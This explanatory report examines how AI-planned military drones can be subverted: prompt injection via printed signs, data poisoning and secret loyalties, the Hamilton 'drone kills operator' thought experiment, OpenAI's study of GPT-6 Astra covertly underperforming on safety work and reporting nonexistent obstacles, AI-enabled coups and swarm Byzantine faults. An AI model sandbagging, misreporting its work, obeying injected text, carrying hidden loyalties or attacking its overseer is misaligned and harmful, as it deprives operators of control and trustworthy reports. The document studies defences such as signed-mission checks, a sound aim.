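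All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse. Burbano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the robot's task and general instructions and could test signs on the same model beforehand. An enemy would rarely know that much about a military drone unless it had captured one with readable files.

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences. Telling the model to ignore any instructions in the scene cut the attackers' success rate on GPT-4o from 27 to 6.7 per cent and almost eliminated it on Gemini. Asking the model to review its plan in a separate call reduced the rate to 4.1 per cent on GPT-4o and 2.9 per cent on Gemini. Covering all the text in the image before the model received it stopped every attack, but it also prevents the robot from reading anything. This makes a drone more dangerous in another way, because it cannot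 read the word "hospital" on a roof.

### Checking each action against a signed mission

Engineers can also assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and stop it from acting outside its orders when that happens. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot sent to deliver medicine to nurse station 101. A printed notice says that station 101 is closed and that packages should go to 103. The model changes the destination, and the robot drives there slowly without hitting anyone. A safety check for collisions and excessive speed finds nothing wrong, although nobody with authority chose station 103.

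The threat model assumes that the attacker controls all of the planning model's visual, audio and retrieved inputs, and can even control the model itself. It also assumes that the attacker does not have the operator's signing key and cannot alter the checking program, its clock, or the trusted estimate of the robot's position.

Before the robot starts, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission. It lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, numerical limits such as speed, and an expiry time. The operator confirms the mission and signs it with a private key. From then on the language model can only propose actions. A conventional program outside the model compares every field of each proposal with the signed mission and rejects the proposal if a single one does not fit. A second program checks physical safety. For an action *a*:

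E(a) = A(a) × S(a)

Here A(a) is 1 if the action lies within the signed mission and 0 otherwise, and S(a) is 1 if the action is physically safe and 0 otherwise. The robot acts only when E(a) is 1. The checking program also tracks where each piece of information came from. Text from the camera may describe the surroundings, but only a newly signed mission can change the destination.

Chepuri and Srivastava wrote eleven actions that were physically harmless but unauthorised. The safety check alone allowed all eleven, while the two checks together blocked them all and still allowed seven legitimate actions. The researchers then gave two language models real missions, along with injected text disguised as a camera reading, an audio transcript or a printed note. Half the trials used fixed wording that grew more insistent over up to three rounds. In the other half, another model rewrote the injection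 after receiving the tested model's reply.

| Planning model | Injected text | Trials in which the model followed it | Resulting actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed wording | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten by a model | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed wording | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten by a model | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

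The models followed the injection in 109 of 240 trials (45 per cent), and the check rejected the resulting action every time. The models differed so much that an owner who swapped one for the other to save money could make a robot several times easier to mislead without changing how it did its normal work.

The checking program compares fields and always returns the same result for the same input, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The score depends mostly on whether the mission contains the right restrictions. In an early test, a mission allowed the robot to return to base but left out the condition that its battery had to be low. The model proposed returning, and the check let the action through. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the check rejected the same action. The trials used written descriptions of actions, with no robot or simulator, so they did not test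 whether software can correctly translate a model's plan into those descriptions on a moving machine.

Burbano and colleagues doubt that authentication is a general answer, because it requires a closed list of trusted people, and a robot on a public street may have to obey a road worker it has never met. The objection is weaker for weapons, because an army does have a list of who may give orders. The patrol drone's mission could permit attacks only on armoured vehicles on the north bank before six in the evening. No painted board could then authorise an attack on the south bank. But a jammed drone could not receive a newly signed mission, so it would have to finish the old one or abandon it.

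False signals and false labels can still get around the check. If spoofing has shifted the drone's computed position, the program checks the mission against the wrong location and may approve a strike on the south bank. In another of Burbano and colleagues' tests, a model had to find a particular department's police car, and a false label on a civilian sports car led it to identify that car as the police car. A machine given a valid order to follow the police car would then follow the wrong vehicle. On a battlefield, a machine given a valid order to attack enemy armour could similarly attack a friendly vehicle with the wrong words on its side.

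A weapon should also heed some people who have no key. Soldiers who want to surrender may hold up a white flag or a written message, and a drone that ignores everything unauthenticated would ignore them too. One compromise is to let such messages stop an attack but never start one. The enemy could then shield its tanks with false signs, which is a real drawback, but an attacker could not use those signs to turn the drone on its owner.

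### Poisoned documents

A false sign usually affects a machine only while the sign's text remains in the model's input, but a change made during training stays in the weights and reaches every drone that gets a copy of the model.

In the October 2025 experiment described earlier, about 250 poisoned documents, each linking a chosen phrase to meaningless text, were enough to make language models produce gibberish. Using 100 documents did not work reliably. The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights).

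An attacker needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents for every size of model, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up only about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

This is still far from making a machine fight for the other side. A model can produce gibberish just by failing, but a drone that serves the enemy has to keep working well. Its model would have to recognise the right situation through a camera and choose an action that helped the enemy, and this hidden behaviour would have to survive any further training by the army. The experiment tested none of this, and more complicated behaviour might need far more than 250 documents. If a drone's planner did start to produce gibberish, the server or autopilot would probably reject it, so the enemy would disable the drone without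 gaining any use of it.

### From a backdoor to a secret loyalty

A simple backdoor links one trigger to one response, which need not benefit anyone in particular. A secret loyalty always has a beneficiary, and it can be as narrow as a simple backdoor or much broader, depending on which situations activate it and how freely the model chooses what to do. The table gives examples for the patrol drone.

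| | One fixed action | The model chooses its actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only under a narrow condition** | The drone ignores any vehicle that carries one particular mark. | After a chosen date, the drone looks for ways to help the enemy. |
| **Active in every situation** | The drone always reports one type of enemy vehicle as a lorry. | On every flight, the drone selects whatever helps the enemy most without attracting attention. |

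To ignore one mark, a drone only has to associate a pattern with a response. Looking for opportunities to help the enemy on every flight requires a model that can work out what the enemy would want in unforeseen situations and what the drone's own operators would notice. Researchers have built narrow secret loyalties into research models and found them hard to detect by questioning the models.

### Which defences look promising

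Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a hidden behaviour with a narrow trigger. If the behaviour appeared in one of every 100,000 situations, 10,000 random tests would have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, and testers would need about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance. An attacker can make detection much less likely by using a trigger mark that never occurs by accident.

More training does not reliably remove the behaviour either. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted after standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training meant to expose it sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

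Examining the internal activity of those models worked better. Anthropic researchers found that they could use a simple statistical test of this activity to identify, almost perfectly, when a model was about to misbehave. That is encouraging, but the researchers had created the hidden behaviour themselves, and an enemy who expects such an inspection might plant something harder to detect.

Matched comparisons are useful for finding broad loyalties. Testers give the model pairs of missions that are identical except for which country or company benefits, and look for a consistent difference in what it does. They do not need to know what triggers the loyalty, but they must include the country or company the model favours, and the model must not detect that it is in a test.

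An army can also record where its training data came from and require several people to approve any change to the model's weights, because checking the finished file cannot reveal earlier poisoning.

Limits enforced outside the model look most promising because they do not depend on finding the hidden behaviour. AuthGuard-R's proofs hold even if the attacker fully controls the planner, so the same check should restrain a poisoned model as well as a deceived one. Ramos Silva and Burke also treat the language model as an untrusted commander, and their server enforces its own geographical boundary. No aircraft left the permitted area in 110 trials that tested this boundary.

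But a model can work against its owner without leaving the permitted area. It can search the wrong half of it, arrive late, or falsely report that it found nothing. Each action would be authorised and safe, so it would pass the checks.

### The drone that did not kill its operator

In all of these cases, someone outside the machine causes the change. Whether a machine could decide on its own to change sides is a separate question, and public discussion of it often starts with an event that never happened.

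At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which a drone earned points by destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator sometimes told it not to attack. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said, according to Verdict. In his account, the drone also attacked the communications tower the operator used to reach it. Asia Times and other outlets presented this as a real simulation.

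Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the service had conducted no such simulation, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society added a correction to its website. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* explains that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and said the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

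The thought experiment illustrates a real problem in training, where a system may find a way to earn points that its designers did not intend. Suppose each destroyed site earns 10 points and the operator forbids four attacks out of ten. Over ten sites, a drone that obeys earns 60 points and one that silences the operator earns 100. Silencing the operator earns extra points only if the drone can fire without permission. If the weapon will not release without a signed approval for each shot, a drone that kills its operator earns no more points.

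Even in the story, the drone does not change sides, and it keeps destroying the enemy's missile sites after killing one of its own people.

### Refusal, covert poor performance and defection

A machine that openly refuses an order has not changed sides either. Its operator knows the task is not done and can ask why, change the order or send another aircraft. Language models already refuse some requests, so a drone that uses one as its planner might too, much as Roberts imagined. The enemy could try to provoke refusals with false warnings, but an open refusal at least gives the operator a chance to notice the trick.

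Covert poor performance is harder to deal with, and there is now good evidence of it in one AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published a study of the model, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, on 4 November 2026. Staff had noticed that on AI safety work the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that one researcher's project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

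To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the other. The gap was still 5 percentage points without the cases in which Astra openly refused. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

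The findings suggest that Astra underperformed more from excessive caution than by plan. IT之家 reports that the gap shrank to 0.75 points once the researchers also excluded every case in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50 per cent. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Marcus Williams as saying there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. OpenAI could not rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

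OpenAI's tests involved programming, so they do not show how a model would behave in command of a weapon. An operator would still have reason to worry, because a planner with the same tendency might search half its area and report all of it clear. The operator would receive the same message as after a complete search that found nothing. OpenAI needed matched tasks and repeated trials to measure the gap, and an army would need something similar, such as exercises with hidden targets whose number the examiners know. The enemy might benefit from a poor search but would not have directed it and could not rely on it.

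Active defection would go further. A machine that nobody had deceived or tampered with would begin to work for the enemy, for instance by revealing its own army's positions. To do this, it would need to represent who was fighting whom, have an aim that the enemy's success would advance, and find a way to act on that aim. A program that matches camera images with stored shapes has no such aim. A capable language model could at least reason about the two sides, which makes the idea less absurd than it was when Roberts wrote.

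Researchers have begun testing for a behaviour loosely related to this one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, simulates work inside an AI company to see whether models sabotage safety research unprompted. It has run these tests on several Claude models with Anthropic's cooperation. A model that failed such a test would have worked against its developer without joining the developer's enemy.

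Neither the Hamilton story nor the Astra study provides an example of active defection, so on this evidence it remains hypothetical for weapons. It would also be very difficult to prove. If a drone attacked its own army, investigators would have to rule out a forged order, a false sign, a poisoned model and a misidentified vehicle before concluding that the machine had chosen to attack.

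## Suppliers and commanders who keep control of the machines

The manufacturer writes a drone's updates, a satellite company may carry its messages, and a president or general gives the orders that everyone below passes on. Each of them can use this lawful access to stop the drone, and some can use it to turn the drone on its own side. An outsider who wants to turn the drone has to forge a signal, capture the machine or deceive its software.

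### Routes that need no break-in

Secure boot blocks a captor's firmware but accepts any update the patrol drone's manufacturer has signed. If an employee of the manufacturer adds the army's own vehicles to the target list in a signed update, the drone will install the update and attack those vehicles.

| Route | What the insider controls | Could the insider redirect the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Firmware, target lists and model weights | Yes, once the owner installs the update. |
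| Cloud services | Maps, planning or an AI model on the supplier's computers | Yes, if the drone acts on the answers. Switching the service off only stops it. |
| Satellite link | Whether messages arrive | Only with the command keys as well. |
| Licences | Permission to use, export or repair the equipment | No, but withdrawing permission can ground it. |
| Maintenance access | Keys, files and parts, while the drone is on the ground | Yes. |
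| Top of the chain of command | The orders themselves | Yes, with genuine orders. |

A supplier can stop a machine just by withholding something it needs, but to redirect the machine, the supplier has to deliver something false that passes the owner's tests. The best-documented cases involve withholding. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit used them to store Palestinians' phone calls. Governments can also cut off foreign customers through export licences, even when the customer has no dispute with the supplier. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on two of Anthropic's AI models, then lifted them a few weeks later, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

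### Starlink on Russian drones

Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, connects much of Ukraine's army. Ukraine uses about 30,000 Starlink systems (Euromaidan Press, *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, 2026). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), SpaceX has never officially sold the service in Russia, but reports emerged in 2024 that Russian troops were using terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men.

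In late 2025 Russian units began fixing Starlink terminals to attack drones. The satellite link let an operator steer a drone in real time from far away, and Ukrainian jamming had little effect on it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes how the link extended the drones' range. The Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of 30 kilometres, but with Starlink, Russian forces used Molniyas against vehicles on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front. The BM-35 is a larger drone, and its range reportedly grew from 200 kilometres to as much as 500. Some flew over Kyiv.

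SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. Ukraine's government also adopted a whitelist, under which only approved Starlink terminals would receive service. *Countering russian drones* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains the procedure. Civilians submit their terminal's identification numbers at a public service centre, and soldiers submit theirs through military systems. Approved terminals work only when they are stationary or moving slowly. A BM-35 drone reportedly flies at 150 to 200 kilometres an hour, so the speed limit should stop it from using even a terminal that someone registered on Russia's behalf.

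The Institute for the Study of War found that by late February the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit supply lines at long range. The institute did not expect the block to end strikes closer to the front, and Russian forces were looking for substitutes, such as networks in which drones relay one another's signals.

SpaceX disabled a link but did not take over any drone. It carried the Russian operators' messages, but no public evidence shows that it could have created commands the drones would accept. Russia had built a weapon that depended on a service SpaceX could withdraw, and used the weapon for about three months before SpaceX did so.

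Ukraine also depends on SpaceX. The whitelist worked because the company agreed to enforce it, but in 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol for an attack on the Russian fleet.

### Could the United States switch off exported F-35s?

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it for about a week. European politicians began to ask whether Washington could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The F-35 has a pilot, but a buyer of uncrewed aircraft faces the same problem. The debate often confused a remote off switch with dependence on American parts and updates.

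A remote switch in the F-35 would be a hidden command that stops the aircraft from flying or fighting. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office said there was none, and Belgian and Swiss defence officials also rejected the idea. These denials come from the seller and from governments that have to defend an expensive purchase, and few outsiders can inspect the software. Still, nobody has published evidence of a switch, and building one would be dangerous for the United States, because an enemy who discovered it might be able to ground American F-35s too. Some other machines do have remote locks. In 2022 a Ukrainian dealer used them on John Deere farm machinery that Russian troops had taken from Melitopol to Chechnya.

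Foreign F-35s depend on spare parts from a shared pool, American maintenance software, and mission data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. Most foreign customers get these files from laboratories in the United States. An F-35 with an old file can still take off, but it gets worse at recognising threats as the enemy changes its radars.

A shortage of parts takes effect gradually. In an invented example, a country starts with 40 working jets and each month loses 3 per cent of those left to faults it cannot repair. It has about 28 after one year and 19 after two. Mechanics could slow the decline by taking parts from broken aircraft. Iran did this with its American F-14s after the United States cut off parts following the 1979 revolution, and kept some flying for decades.

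The United States can also refuse delivery. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and Turkey never received the jets built for it. Israel has reduced its dependence by negotiating the right to install some of its own electronics and do more of its own maintenance. In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, then the Dutch state secretary for defence, said that an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. Even if that is possible, the owner would still need a supplier for spare parts such as engines.

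This evidence suggests that the United States could weaken an ally's fleet over months, but nothing public shows that it could stop the jets in flight or turn them against their owners.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The same distinction, between reaching into a delivered product and controlling what is supplied later, mattered in an American court case in 2026. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with a version of its language model, Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it said Claude could not yet do reliably.

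On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused, and in early March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. In a four-page memo justifying the decision, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed Claude model, shut it down or read what the military types into it. A deployed model does not change on its own. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The company's two restrictions existed only in the contract,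 so it had no technical means of enforcing them.

The government's case changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger of updates, and the government's lawyers later described the threat as "model poisoning".

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The law concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. She reasoned that many suppliers could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic stood out only for having questioned and criticised the Pentagon. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Michael had told Anthropic the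 day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

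Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, as the words around it do, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor that insisted on restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review says the ruling might also apply to a developer that can send out updates, or a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

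The two rulings conflict less on the technology than on the law. Katsas was concerned about training before delivery, and Lin's findings about access after delivery do not contradict that concern. A model could surprise a commander with a refusal it learned in training. Such refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A supplier could also, in principle, poison an update, and testers could miss the change if it had a narrow trigger. But any supplier of a large model could cause either problem, and Lin found no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage.

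Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, defends the Pentagon on other grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to treat the company as a potential saboteur.

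On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

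The designation stands unless the full court intervenes. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the government had planned to finish phasing it out by 30 September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*.

### When the commander is the threat

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers followed orders slowly or half-heartedly, and lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, and in its ruling it credited the quick vote partly to the soldiers' passive conduct.

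Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that machines would remove this protection. Their argument, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), runs roughly as follows:

1. A military coup needs soldiers to cooperate. In mature democracies they usually will not, so coups there are rare.
2. AI will eventually be able to replace soldiers completely, and competition between armies will push them to use it.
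3. One person or a small group could gain control of many of these machines.
4. A fraction of the armed forces can be enough to seize power, if the rest do not intervene.

Someone could gain control of military machines in several ways. A head of state could have them built to follow the leader's orders even when those orders are illegal. The head of an AI company could give its AI systems a secret loyalty, which each generation would build into the next until it reached the military's machines. Somebody with far better hacking tools than everyone else could break into many machines at once, especially if the machines shared the same flaws. A plotter might also secretly build new machines instead of taking over the army's.

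The argument assumes AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, and the first three routes also assume that armies have widely deployed autonomous machines. Davidson and his co-authors say that today's systems fall far short of this. They do not assume that one company leads the field, that the country is a democracy, or that developers can make AI reliably pursue the goals they choose.

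Replacing soldiers with AI could make it much easier to get every unit to obey a coup order. Suppose a coup needs 20 unit commanders, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.8^20, or about 1.2 per cent. If copies of one AI model command all 20 units and respond to the order in the same way, the chance is still 80 per cent. The real difference would be smaller, because officers watch what the others do and so don't decide independently.

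### Where the argument is weakest

The claim that a fraction of the forces can be enough for a coup has some historical support. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the military that they have already won, for instance by announcing it from a captured radio station. Soldiers who dislike the plotters may still do nothing, because nobody wants to fight for the losing side. Davidson thinks 10 per cent of an automated force might be enough if the other 90 per cent stayed inactive.

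But the soldiers Singh describes hold back partly because they do not want to kill their compatriots. They might be much more willing to shoot at robots, particularly if they thought a foreign enemy had hacked the machines. Davidson and his co-authors partly answer this by arguing that plotters with better hacking tools could disable loyal machines, or send false messages through military channels saying that the coup had succeeded.

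The assumption that machines will completely replace people is weaker. Today's attack drones need people to charge their batteries, load their explosives and repair them, and those people can also refuse. Drones also cannot do administrative work such as running a ministry. The paper argues that future AI and robots will do all this work too. If so, the danger depends heavily on how long people remain in these supporting jobs, and an army could choose to keep them there.

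Secret loyalty is the most speculative route for now. Forethought concedes that AI deception is currently basic and easy to detect, and that secretly inserting a loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult. The risk grows if the developer's own AI becomes much better than its auditors' tools. It is smaller if several companies' AI systems remain about equally capable, because one company's systems could help check another's.

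Hackers have to break into many machines at nearly the same time, which would be harder if the drones differed in design or had no radio receiver. Cheap mass production makes it easier, because it encourages armies to put the same software in everything.

Openly programming machines to obey one leader is the most plausible of the routes because it requires no hidden code or break-in. In many countries the head of state is already the lawful commander-in-chief. Davidson says it might be completely legal under current American law to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions. An army in a hurry could adopt that design without anyone intending a coup.

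### Several suppliers and limits on command

Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to control the whole force. Suppose five suppliers each provide a fifth of the machines, and each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of being subverted. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five are subverted is about one in 300 million. But the probability that at least one is subverted is 9.6 per cent, up from 2 per cent with a single supplier.

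That would not be worthwhile if Davidson is right that a tenth of the force could be enough, because one bad supplier would control a fifth. The other suppliers' machines must therefore be able to resist, either on their own or under human control. The suppliers must also be independent of each other. If all five use the same company's AI to write their software, that company could subvert every machine, so Forethought recommends using several AI developers as well as several manufacturers.

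Armies can also limit how many machines one person may direct. With a limit of 100 per officer, a plotter who needed 1,000 machines would have to win over ten officers. That is far fewer than 1,000 soldiers, but any of the ten could refuse or raise the alarm. Armies can also require several people to approve an order to a large group of machines. A machine could enforce this by accepting only orders signed with the keys of, say, any three out of five officers.

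Requiring three signatures instead of all five keeps the force usable in war. If each officer can be reached 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least three will be available 99 per cent of the time, but all five only 59 per cent. Heavy jamming could still cut off all five at once. A president who can dismiss officers could also fill all five posts with loyalists, so the rule needs safeguards on appointments.

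### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

The most direct way to replace a soldier's conscience is to build machines that put the law above their commander's orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders, and they tentatively suggest barring fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. They admit the details are hard. During a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what is legal, and a machine may lack the information to judge. A machine trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without a rule for which comes first, might obey the head of state over the law.

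Commanders object that a machine that can refuse orders is less predictable. This is close to the worry Katsas expressed about Claude, and mistaken refusals could be common. If one order in 10,000 were unlawful, a machine that refused 99 per cent of unlawful orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones would refuse about 100 lawful orders for every unlawful one. Those mistakes would harm soldiers waiting for support, and their commanders would soon want the feature removed.

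One reply is that complete obedience is predictable only to the person giving the orders, because everyone else has to guess what that person will do. Armies also already accept some unpredictability from soldiers, who have a duty to refuse clearly criminal orders.

A better reply is to limit refusals to a few fixed cases. Software outside the AI model could enforce a boundary around the parliament as predictably as the signed-mission check described earlier, and commanders could test it before a war. It would not block most unlawful orders, but it would block an attempt to send the machines into parliament, which is one of the obvious moves in a coup. A language model that judged the legality of orders more broadly would cover more cases but be much harder to predict, so it seems better suited to warning a human officer than to overruling one.

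Anthropic set its two restrictions itself, and the Pentagon objected to a private company having that power. If a legislature set the rules for when machines refuse orders, no supplier would have a veto and commanders would know the limits in advance. But anyone who could remove those rules in a software update could still prepare the machines for a coup. Changing the rules should therefore require at least as many signatures as ordering an attack.

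## How one compromised machine affects a group

Cooperating drones act on information from one another as well as on orders from an operator. An adversary who takes over one drone, or corrupts what it reports, may be able to make the others attack the wrong place or abandon the right one. This can happen even if the adversary has no command of the other drones and every order they receive is genuine.

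### The swarms in use in Ukraine

The harm one false report can do depends on how much information the drones share. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) distinguishes a swarm, whose members exchange information and reassign targets after losses, from a salvo, in which many drones fly stored routes at the same time. If someone alters one drone in a salvo, the rest still fly their stored routes.

The swarms known to be fighting in Ukraine are small. Early swarm software from the Ukrainian-American company Swarmer has been used in combat since April 2024, according to its US chief executive, who spoke to AFP for *Sci-fi or battlefield reality*, published in The Standard. A typical mission uses one scout and two bombers, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The operator marks targets in the scout's video and orders the strike. The software then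 decides when each bomber attacks, based on its distance from the target, battery charge and remaining bombs. Swarmer has tested the software with up to 25 drones and designed it for up to 690.

Other Ukrainian systems also leave the choice of target to people. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes one called Pasika, in which drones fly themselves to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator assigns targets. Mukhina reported in *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) that a unit called Lasar's Group has a single operator run a raid by five bombers. Ukraine's deputy commander-in-chief, Andrii Lebedenko, told AFP that the country's swarm projects were growing but "not large-scale".

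An article in the Russian defence ministry's journal claims that groups of 20 to 30 Geran-2 drones use AI to divide reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles, according to TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses*. The article also claims that these groups overloaded Ukrainian defences by 300 to 400 per cent in February 2026. The same number of drones could overload air defences without cooperating, so the figure is weak evidence of cooperation. A month after the TASS report, Militarnyi wrote that there was no public evidence of Shaheds redistributing targets among themselves in large attacks.

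Russia's V2U attack drone has a simple form of cooperation. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which show its place in a queue of targets. If the second drone's camera shows that the first has missed, the second takes over the first one's target. But according to The Straits Times, a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and take its followers with it. One drone's error can spread this way to others that are working properly. An enemy might be able to cause the same confusion deliberately with a drone painted the right colour, though nobody has reported such an attack.

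### How far one false report can move an average

In more advanced groups, the machines share their positions, their estimates of where targets are, and their votes on what to do. A compromised machine can open a gap in a search pattern by reporting a false position, or end an attack early by falsely reporting that a target is already destroyed.

Suppose ten drones are watching an enemy vehicle on a straight road, and each broadcasts an estimate of its distance from a bridge. Nine of them report 996, 997, 998 and so on up to 1,004 metres. The tenth is under enemy control and reports *x*. If the group strikes at the average of all ten estimates, it will strike at:

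average = (9,000 + *x*) ÷ 10 = 900 + *x*/10

The enemy can put the average anywhere by choosing *x*, the value the compromised machine reports. If a friendly unit is parked 1,500 metres from the bridge, a report of 6,000 metres will move the average to 1,500 metres and direct the strike onto the unit.

| Tenth drone's report | Average of all ten | Average without the highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
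| 1,000 m (correct) | 1,000 m | 1,000 m |
| 2,000 m | 1,100 m | 1,000.5 m |
| 6,000 m | 1,500 m | 1,000.5 m |
| 100,000 m | 10,900 m | 1,000.5 m |

Discarding the highest and lowest estimates limits the error to half a metre. This removes an extreme false report, and any false report that remains must fall between two genuine ones. To protect against *f* members that send false data for any reason, the group discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest estimates. Ten drones can do this for up to four such members, which leaves two estimates to average.

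Discarding the estimate that differs most from the others may remove the correct one. If nine drones see a decoy from the front and the tenth sees from behind that the real vehicle is elsewhere, the group will discard the only useful report.

### Why ten drones can tolerate three liars

Discarding extremes also assumes that every drone has received the same ten estimates, but a compromised drone can send different reports to different members. Suppose seven honest drones vote on whether to attack, four for and three against. Three compromised drones tell some members that they vote to attack and tell the others that they vote to wait. Every honest drone counts correctly, but some count seven to three for attacking and the others count six to four for waiting, so the group splits.

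*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this difficulty as one of generals, some of them traitors, who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A solution must make all loyal generals follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave. Engineers now call a component "Byzantine" if it may do anything, including send contradictory messages. Without signed messages, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* liars, so tolerating three liars takes at least ten members.

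A simple majority is not enough in a group of three. Suppose the commander orders drone A to attack, and drone B tells A that it was ordered to retreat. Either B's report is false or the commander sent two different orders, but A receives the same messages in both cases and cannot tell which happened. A fourth member would give A another report, so A could follow the majority. Swarmer's usual team of three is too small for this protection, but it needs it less because a person chooses the targets.

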